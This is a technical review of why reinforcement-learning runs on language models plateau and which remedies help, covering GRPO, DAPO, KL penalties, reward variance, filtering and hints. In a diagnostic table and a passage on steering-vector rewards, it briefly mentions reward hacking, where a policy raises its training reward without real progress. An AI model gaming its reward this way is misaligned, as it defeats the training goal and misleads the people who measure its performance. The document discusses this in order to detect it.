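The team observed that "the KL term may increasingly dominate the loss" and that policy updates then shrink. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, sometimes after a sudden jump in the KL divergence, they did a hard reset, making a recent copy of the policy the new reference and clearing the optimizer's running averages. By the end of training, the model had improved by an average of 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on code and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

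Resetting the reference model to the current policy removes the KL penalty's pull and changes which policy is best under the objective, but it leaves the current policy and the reward variance on each prompt unchanged. Since the model improved afterward, its outputs must still have differed in reward, so a complete lack of reward variance can't have caused the earlier trouble.

It is hard to confirm from the loss that the KL penalty caused a plateau, because the loss value is a poor guide to the size of the updates. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the reward part of the loss starts each round near zero even when its gradient is large. The KL part is positive and grows as the policy moves, so it can dominate the logged loss even in a healthy run. To find out which part controls the updates, a team would have to log the size of each gradient separately.

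Even a KL coefficient of 0.0001 could matter, because the divergence adds up over a whole output. At that coefficient, 100 units of KL divergence cancel a gain of 0.01 in average reward, and over 8,000 tokens, 100 units is only 0.0125 per token. A long training run could plausibly reach the point where small further gains in reward no longer outweigh the added penalty.

Another possible explanation is that NVIDIA estimated the KL penalty with K3. If the policy samples a token that has become 100,000 times less likely than under the reference, the multiplier in K3's gradient is about −100,000. Even after multiplication by the penalty coefficient of 0.0001, it is about ten times a typical advantage. Such tokens are very rare, but each batch contained 4,096 outputs and probably millions of tokens. A few of them could cause a sudden jump in the measured divergence, and resetting the reference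 to the current policy would remove the problem by making all the ratios equal to one. This is a calculation from the formula, not something NVIDIA reported.

Runs 1 and 2 give the cleanest comparison because the set-up stayed the same apart from the reset, but the reset changed both the reference and the optimizer. One burst of large gradients can shrink Adam's steps for hundreds of updates, so clearing its running averages could restore progress without any change to the reference. Run 2 also followed a fall in scores rather than a plateau. In runs 6 and 7, the larger groups could have produced the gains. Separate trials that reset only the reference, reset only the optimizer or set λ to zero would show which change mattered. NVIDIA's published ablations cover sampling temperature, clipping, filtering and ways to preserve entropy, but they don't include these trials.

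The temperature trials support the idea that loss of diversity hinders progress. At a temperature of 0.6, which makes outputs less varied, reward and test scores fell early in training. At 1.2, reward started lower but rose steadily and overtook that of the 0.6 run. In a separate trial without a KL penalty or any other protection, entropy dropped sharply. Adding the small penalty slowed this drop. The penalty may therefore have prevented one kind of plateau early in training and contributed to another kind later.

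### A plateau that resets did not end

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a later ProRL model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps, although its recipe included reference resets. It continued training the model with either 16 or 512 outputs per prompt.

| Further training | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 outputs, 225 steps | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
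| 16 outputs, 535 steps | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 outputs, 107 steps | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 outputs, 191 steps | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The gains are small, but they show that the model had not reached its limit at step 3,000. The share of samples from mixed groups was 41% with 16 outputs per prompt and 62% with 512. About a fifth of the samples therefore came from prompts whose outputs all got the same reward in small groups but included an occasional success or failure in large ones.

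According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a group needs about 1/(8εp(1 − p)) outputs to come within a fraction ε of the gradient that a very large group would give, where p is the prompt's success rate. For ε = 0.1, this is 5 outputs at a success rate of 50% and 126 at 1%. Groups of 16 are therefore large enough for prompts of medium difficulty but miss most of the signal from very hard or very easy ones.

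More outputs also make the gradient less noisy, even on prompts that already had mixed groups. Liu and colleagues also used a quarter as many prompts per step and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which makes it about 2.8 times as high. The comparison can't separate these effects, but it suggests that sampling too few outputs per prompt can cause a plateau before either the reward or the model has reached its limit.

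### What the reward curve leaves out

An average reward of 0.5, close to the plateau in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, can occur with or without a reward gradient. If the model solves half of its prompts every time and never solves the rest, every prompt has zero reward variance and every group is tied, so no reward gradient remains. If it instead solves each prompt half of the time, the variance is as high as possible and fewer than 1% of groups of eight are tied, so there is plenty of reward gradient and the plateau has another cause.

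Filtering can also make the curve misleading. Many recipes, including those in *Olmo 3* and *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), remove tied groups before the update. Suppose a model starts with a 50% success rate on every prompt and then learns to solve 60% of the prompts every time. Its true average rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the average over groups that pass the filter stays near 0.5. The share of ties also has to be measured before filtering, because afterward it is always zero. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* kept the discarded groups in its reward log for this reason.

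A lower reward curve doesn't always mean a worse model. AllenAI's team found that training on a mix of subjects gave a lower training reward in each subject than training on that subject alone, but test results were similar or better. Their main runs had no KL penalty and replaced groups of outputs that all received the same reward with new groups. Reward rose steadily, and the 32-billion-parameter model had not fully levelled off after 2,300 steps. Long training can therefore avoid an early plateau, but the recipe differs from plain GRPO in too many ways to credit any single change.

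The next table gives the trace that each explanation would leave and a change that would help to test it.

| Explanation | Trace in the logs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Low reward variance at the start | Low reward from the first step, little spread within prompts, KL near zero | Search many reference samples for much better outputs |
| Prompts already solved | Reward near its maximum, growing share of all-right groups | Add harder prompts |
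| Balance between reward and penalty | Raw rewards vary within prompts but r^KL hardly does, KL steady | Lower λ |
| Loss of output diversity | Entropy falls before the reward flattens, more ties | Raise the sampling temperature |
| Reward hacking | Training reward rises while independent scores flatten or fall | Use a separate judge |
| Noisy gradients | Many mixed groups, large updates in inconsistent directions | Use larger groups or batches |
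| Poor learning rate | Many mixed groups, KL almost still or jumping | Change only the learning rate |

Some of these traces are ambiguous. AllenAI's team got better results from a starting model with lower entropy, which also solved more competition problems when given several attempts, so low entropy isn't always harmful. Lowering λ can fail to raise the reward even when the penalty had determined the old optimum, because the better outputs may be too rare for training to reach. The learning rate can also distort comparisons between runs. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* evaluated two of the methods while their learning rates were still warming up, and a third after its warm-up had finished.

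Several causes can also occur in sequence. A policy may lose diversity, which produces more tied rewards, so the KL penalty determines more of the update. By the time the reward is flat, the logs show all three, and only the order in which they appeared indicates which one led to the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore recommends logging the share of tied groups from the first step.

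Few reports publish the reward variance for each prompt, although GRPO already computes the standard deviation of every group. This omission matters more for training on human preferences, where the share of exact ties would be close to zero even if nearly all the reward differences were too small to matter. For those runs, the useful figure is the standard deviation within each prompt divided by the KL coefficient λ, measured at the start of training and again when the reward flattens.

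## Trials of remedies

In 2023, Razin and colleagues tried three simple fixes on NarrativeQA, where RL had left the reward flat. None of the fixes, which included a higher learning rate and more random sampling, raised the training reward above the result with default settings, but a round of SFT before RL multiplied it by five.

| Training on NarrativeQA | Training reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
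| PPO, default settings | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 | 0.020, 0.048, 0.012 |
| Temperature 1.5, 2 or 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 | 0.118, 0.104, 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 | 0.113, 0.019, 0.013 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.537 | 0.544 |

### Larger steps and more random outputs

A higher learning rate has the same limitation as Adam because it scales the update for the whole batch, not for each prompt. It amplifies the sampling noise along with the signal.

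Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before softmax makes unlikely outputs more likely. In the two-output example, a temperature of 2 would raise the good output's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.01. But a language model has an enormous number of bad outputs, and unlikely ones become more likely too. If a prompt has one good output and 9,999 bad ones, all equally likely, temperature changes nothing. An entropy bonus has the same weakness, because it rewards variety whether or not the new outputs are good. Razin and colleagues expected both methods to produce some gradient, but not in a useful direction, and found that neither substantially reduced the number of low-variance inputs.

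Adjusting the sampling temperature can help a model that can already do the task. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts it for each prompt based on how often that prompt has produced tied groups, which improved results on several mathematics benchmarks. A competent mathematics model probably produces both right and wrong answers readily, while T5-base on NarrativeQA mostly copied the plot summary.

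### Imitation first

In the two-output example, SFT takes about 3.6 units of time to raise the good output's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1. Policy gradient then takes another 6.6 units to reach 0.5, compared with 5,009 units without SFT.

SFT alone had reached 0.493 on NarrativeQA in the earlier comparison, so imitation could account for most of the 0.537, and the result doesn't prove that SFT worked by restoring reward variance. In a more informative trial, SFT used only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, and RL still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. The model can't learn the answers to the other questions from these labels, but it can learn to answer a question instead of continuing the text. Razin and colleagues also found far fewer low-variance inputs after this short SFT phase.

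In the reported results, RL raised the reward roughly 5 to 18 times as much after SFT as it did without SFT. This ratio is unreliable because RL without SFT hardly changed the reward, and when the divisor is close to zero, a small change in it greatly changes the ratio.

When a run has a KL penalty, SFT also changes the optimal policy. The SFT model normally becomes the reference policy, so if SFT makes an output more common, RL can later raise it to a high probability with a smaller KL penalty. In case B from the discussion of the penalty, the reward advantage is 1 and λ = 0.5. From a starting probability of 0.0001, the best policy produces the good output 0.07% of the time. If SFT first raises that probability to 10% and the resulting model becomes the reference, the best policy produces it 45% of the time. Changing the optimizer could not have achieved this, because the old optimum was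 itself close to the starting policy.

### Multiplying the rewards

Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies both the expected gradient and the noise by 100. Suppose the good output has a probability of 0.0001, and the software estimates the gradient on its logit from one sample, using the exact average reward as the baseline. The estimate has a mean of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.01. After the multiplication, these become 0.01 and 1. Either way, the software must average about 10,000 samples to bring the standard deviation down to the size of the mean. The multiplication also enlarges the reward model's errors and weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

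GRPO's division by the standard deviation is more selective because it enlarges rewards most on the prompts where they vary least. If GRPO could use the exact standard deviation for the rare output, 0.01, the division would make the gradient 100 times as large. Even though this increase shrinks as the output becomes common, the time to reach 50% would fall from 5,009 to about 100.

A group of 16 samples gives a much smaller boost. Only 0.16% of such groups contain a success, and the rest give no reward gradient. A group with one success has a standard deviation of 0.242, so dividing by it multiplies the group's advantages by about 4. On average, the time to reach 50% would fall to roughly 1,300. A hundredfold boost would need groups of about 10,000 samples.

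In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation of rewards because it gives more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that, with large groups, the division makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. A small improvement in p then has a weight of 2 at a success rate of 50%, and about 10 at 1% or 99%. A remedy for stalling needs the extra weight on hard prompts. The extra weight on prompts the model already solves is harder to defend, but both objectives are highest when the model solves everything.

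Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, which drops GRPO's divisions by the standard deviation of rewards and by output length. Its advantages equal those of RLOO up to a constant factor. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reward rose similarly under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO produced shorter wrong answers. The trial is weak evidence about the standard deviation because it removed both divisions at once, and the shorter answers probably come from removing the division by length.

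In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and varied only the normalisation, dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all. The three versions performed about the same. This may be because, with 16 outputs and rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation of a group containing both rewards must lie between 0.242 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of 2.1 at most. Scores from a learned reward model have no such minimum standard deviation, so the division can amplify differences much more, whether they are real or meaningless.

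### Training on prompts with mixed results

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularised a different approach, dynamic sampling. The software samples 16 answers for each prompt, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full.

Qwen2.5-32B trained with plain GRPO scored 30 on the AIME 2024 competition. DAPO's other changes raised the score to 42, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50. The developers added the changes one after another, so the 8-point gain is the effect of dynamic sampling on top of the other changes. DAPO has no KL penalty.

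DAPO also lets the probability of rare outputs rise faster by raising PPO's upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 28%, while leaving the lower one at 20%. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% in each round. After the change, entropy rose and the score went from 36 to 38.

Dynamic sampling helps because it replaces tied groups with mixed ones, which make the batch gradient larger and less noisy. This requires extra samples, and *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) measured how many. On the paper's harder dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model at first solved only about 2% of the problems in each batch, so a full batch of mixed groups took about 50 times as many outputs. Over the whole run, dynamic sampling needed 5.3 times as many outputs as GRPO for the same number of gradient steps, and its average accuracy was 49.6%,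 compared with 49.9% for GRPO. With a smaller model on easier problems, it needed 2.5 times as many outputs and raised accuracy from 31.1% to 32.9%. Neither result is close to DAPO's gain of 8 points, which is clearly not typical.

*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow a run, because a few very long answers usually determine how long generation takes. Several methods still try to avoid sampling prompts whose answers will tie. GRESO, one of the methods in Le and colleagues' comparison, skips prompts that have recently tied, which reduced the resources used by the large run from 5.3 to 4 times those used by GRPO. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) groups prompts of similar difficulty into bins, so that each result also updates the estimates for unsampled prompts in the same bin. *Where Groups Split* (2026) uses a small predictor, called a probe, to guess which prompts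 will give mixed groups before the model answers any of them.

### How strict should the filter be?

Bae, Hong and colleagues tested several filters in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if the share of correct answers fell within a chosen range. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

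| Prompts kept | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3 | 39.6 |
| All except all-wrong groups | 24.9 | – |
| All except all-right groups | 24.2 | – |
| Only mixed groups | 27.3 | 39.9 |
| Success rate between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 | 41.8 |

Removing only one kind of tied group gave worse results than removing none, which is odd because neither kind carries a signal about correctness. Some of the differences are probably noise, since a single question changes the AIME score by 3.3 points and the average by about 0.7. The advantage of the strictest range in the table is easier to believe, because it appears at both model sizes and the 3-billion-parameter model's scores rose fairly steadily as the range narrowed. A model trained with an even narrower range, from 0.4 to 0.6, scored 29.9 and needed so many extra samples that training took longer overall.

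Bae and colleagues justify their filter with a lower bound on how far the starting policy is from the best policy under the KL penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π*) ≥ p(1 − p)/(2λ²). The bound is wrong for prompts of medium difficulty. At a success rate of 50% and λ = 0.05, the formula gives 50, but the exact divergence is 9.3. At a success rate of 1%, the exact divergence is 15.2, so the best policy is further away on the harder prompt. The formula is an approximation that holds only when reward differences are small compared with λ. Medium prompts are good for training because their gradients are large, not because the policy has the most to gain on them.

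A strict filter can make the problem worse for the hardest prompts. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 outputs contains at least one success 15% of the time, and GRPO and DAPO both learn from such a group. A filter that requires a success rate above 0.3 keeps only groups with at least five successes, which occur about 4 times in 10 million, so it discards nearly all the rare successes that could have started the model learning.

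*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for leaving hard prompts unlearned, and instead spends more samples on them. It samples a prompt in rounds until it has enough right and wrong answers or reaches a cap. This works for moderately hard prompts, but if the model answers correctly with probability p, it needs an average of 1/p samples to get one correct answer. At a probability of 0.0001 that is 10,000 samples, so it will usually reach the cap first.

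*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises another objection to dynamic sampling. It proves that on hard prompts the filter increases the average penalty for wrong answers much more than the average reward for right ones, and argues that the model therefore learns what to avoid instead of what to do. But these averages are misleading, since the average penalty rises only because the filter removes groups in which every answer is wrong and has zero advantage. The advantages within each remaining group stay the same. With one success among eight answers, the success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38, with or without the filter.

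Filtering can also stop helping late in a run. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that accuracy peaked around step 75, after which dynamic sampling held back further improvement. The paper suggests that the filter may remove the correct answers and leave only inferior ones. But DAPO keeps or discards whole groups, so this can't be the reason, and the cause remains unclear.

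In runs with a KL penalty, a tied group still contributes its penalty, so a filter for tied groups must also either keep or drop that penalty. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) removed tied groups from the KL and entropy terms as well, which reduced instability on hard problems but did not eliminate it. Dropping both terms gave the most stable runs, so the final recipe uses them only on easy problems.

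Khatri and colleagues include two filters in ScaleRL, their recommended recipe. One removes tied groups, and the other stops sampling prompts once the model solves them at least 90% of the time. They conclude from more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments that the order of the training data, the normalisation of advantages and similar choices mostly change how fast a run approaches its ceiling, and hardly move the ceiling. However, computing the logits with 32-bit numbers raised the projected ceiling from a success rate of 0.52 to 0.61. Without this comparison, someone might well have blamed tied rewards for the plateau at 0.52.

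### Changing the scores

The proofs suggest a more direct remedy: give the outputs more widely spaced rewards. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* does this separately for each group of sampled answers. It looks for new rewards z₁, …, zₙ that maximise

Σ pᵢ zᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the answer's probability under the reference policy, rescaled so that the group's probabilities sum to one. The new rewards must stay within fixed limits, keep the same weighted average and keep the answers in the same order. With the average fixed, a larger sum of squares means a larger variance.

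In the solution, the best answers always get the highest allowed reward, the worst get the lowest, and any in between share a single value. Suppose four equally likely answers have rewards of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and the limits are 0 and 1. The new rewards are 1, 1, 0.06 and 0, and the variance rises almost 1,900-fold, from 0.000125 to 0.236.

Tests of the method used GRPO on Pythia, with the UltraFeedback prompts, eight answers per prompt and two public reward models. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. After the same number of steps, the method reached a higher true reward than plain GRPO with both reward models, on both training and test prompts. Each result is an average of four runs. The method adds negligible computation.

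These results don't show that the higher variance caused the improvement, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any change in overall scale. In the example, plain GRPO gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the reshaped rewards give 1.00, 1.00, −0.94 and −1.06. The updates are about the same size but are distributed differently over the answers. The adjustment turns fine-grained scores into nearly pass-or-fail ones. That might help by making the updates less sensitive to extreme scores, but it treats 0.52 and 0.51 as very different, even though the gap could easily be reward-model error. A trial with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would test the theory better.

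The method behaves differently on long answers because one answer in the group usually has nearly all the weight. The probabilities of two answers of several hundred tokens can easily differ by a factor of a billion. To preserve the weighted average, the dominant answer must keep roughly its old reward, while better answers move to the top of the range and worse ones to the bottom. In effect, the method rewards each answer according to whether it is better than the one most probable under the reference policy.

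Another option is to change how the reward model is trained. Razin and colleagues suggest encouraging a larger margin between preferred and rejected answers, though they consider it an open question how best to increase the variance. The larger margin would have to come from separating answers that the current reward model fails to distinguish, because stretching all the scores would be no better than multiplying them.

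Averaging several reward models can reduce reward variance, because the variance of an average is never larger than the average of the variances. If two reward models each have a variance of 1 and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.75. An ensemble may still be worth using, because much of the variance it removes comes from disagreement between the models, and the policy gains nothing by learning from their errors. Partial credit is more likely to add useful variance, as it did for the programming tasks in *RL Grokking Recipe*.

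### Learning from tied groups

Unlike DAPO, RL-ZVP (Le and colleagues) trains on the tied groups. It gives tokens positive advantages when a group's answers are all correct and negative advantages when they are all wrong. The more uncertain the model was at a token, measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution, the larger the bonus for a correct answer and the smaller the penalty for a wrong one. Mixed groups get their usual GRPO advantages.

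| Method | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | Outputs sampled | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Outputs sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 1× | 49.9% | 1× |
| Dynamic sampling, same number of steps | 32.9% | 2.5× | 49.6% | 5.3× |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 1× | 55.1% | 1× |

It is hard to see where the extra information comes from. If every possible answer to a prompt is wrong, an advantage of −1 for all of them acts like a constant baseline and has no effect on average. If the success rate is p, the −1 does push in the right direction, since making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely. Its average contribution is

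(1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p,

where G is the group size and ∇p is the gradient of the success rate. This is at most one extra copy of the ordinary policy gradient, which is tiny on such prompts, and it comes with a great deal of noise.

An ablation on the smaller model is consistent with this. GRPO averaged 46.8% on three benchmarks, and the full RL-ZVP averaged 49.9%. Replacing the entropy weights with plain advantages of +1 and −1 lowered RL-ZVP's average to 46.9%, almost the same as GRPO's.

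The gain therefore depends on the entropy weights, but they don't indicate which answers are better either. In an all-right group, a token's weight depends only on the tokens before it, so for a prompt that the model always solves, the update still averages to zero at each position. Two details can make the average nonzero. In all-wrong groups, the weight also depends on the highest entropy anywhere in the answer, and in both kinds of group, the loss is divided by the answer's length. Liu and colleagues had already noted that this division penalises long wrong answers less per token, which encourages longer ones. Answers did become much longer under RL-ZVP, and almost all of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers were wrong at the start of its run. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer reasoning rather than from the tied rewards.

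The gain is also sensitive to the scale of the new advantages. Halving the recommended scale removed the gain, and tripling the scale gave a lower score than GRPO. About 70% of the gain in the ablation came from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 questions.

He and colleagues propose adding virtual reward samples to tied groups. In their experiments, this reduced the share of collapsed groups by 58–63% and improved accuracy without any extra outputs. The reduction proves little on its own, because virtual samples can make the advantages nonzero without distinguishing one answer from another. For example, adding an imaginary success to an all-wrong group puts every real answer the same distance below the average.

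*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives different rewards to different wrong answers. Before training, the model answers the training prompts, and the method records the average difference between its internal activations on right and wrong answers. During training, a wrong answer scores higher if its activations look more like those of a right one, so rewards vary even in a group where every answer is wrong. How useful this variance is depends on how well the activations track progress towards a solution. The policy may learn to imitate the activation pattern without getting closer to the answer.

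A stronger model can supply correct solutions that the policy fails to find. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds an SFT loss on a teacher's correct solutions, but only for prompts where every sampled answer is wrong. Every token of the teacher's solution gets an advantage of +1, however unlikely the policy was to write it. This works like SFT before RL but focuses on the prompts that need it, and it requires a teacher that can solve them.

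### Making success more likely

Some remedies change the answers the policy produces and leave the reward and the loss alone. The simplest is to sample more answers. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, reports that wider exploration reduced the rate of tied groups by 17%. With all of the paper's measures in place, about 5% of groups were still tied.

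Another remedy is to choose samples that differ from one another. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) draws the answers in a group with coordinated random numbers, so they cover more of the policy's distribution than independent draws would. On maze and sudoku problems, this gave fewer tied groups throughout training. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, eight independent answers will all be wrong 34% of the time, but with ideal coordination exactly one would be right. The method helps little when correct answers are very rare, because coordination doesn't change the expected number of successes. At a success rate of 0.0001, at most 0.08% of groups of eight can contain a success, and independent sampling already gets close to that limit. The trial left out problems that were too hard or too easy.

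Hints and partial solutions can raise the success rate. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10,000 attempts. If the prompt contains the first eight steps, the model succeeds 16% of the time, and the reward variance rises from 0.0001 to 0.13. The model can learn the last two steps, then practice with only the first six given, and so on until it starts from the beginning.

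In this case, the gradient trains the model to continue from the hint. Success on the original prompt improves only if what the model learns carries over, and a model that always sees hints may come to depend on them. If training on the last two steps raises each to 90%, the chance of completing the whole proof without help is still only about 0.05%, a fivefold increase that is too small to notice on a reward curve.

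*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a teacher's help to the prompt but doesn't use it in the loss. It compares this method with RL-ZVP and three other methods for groups of answers that are all wrong, two of which train directly on the teacher's solutions. With Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, the prompt-based method scored highest on text, image and video tasks. This suggests that hints can help, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better reward variance.

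Sometimes changing the template, the fixed text around a question, is enough to get correct answers from a model that otherwise gives almost none. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same benchmark questions with different templates. It averaged 38.2% with no template and 0.0% with the one used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A team that saw only the second result might have concluded that the problems were too hard for RL. In milder cases, training can sometimes recover without a change of template. The 1.5-billion-parameter version started at 7.9% with the unsuitable template, and RL still brought it to about 40%, the same level it reached with better templates, as long as the training questions were varied enough.

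Easier questions can also prepare a model for harder ones. When Liu and colleagues used a template that suited the model, training on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school problems, gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on much harder benchmarks. They conclude that RL was reinforcing reasoning the model already had. Easy problems can reinforce that reasoning because the model solves them often enough to get a gradient, but they can't be expected to teach a method it has never learned.
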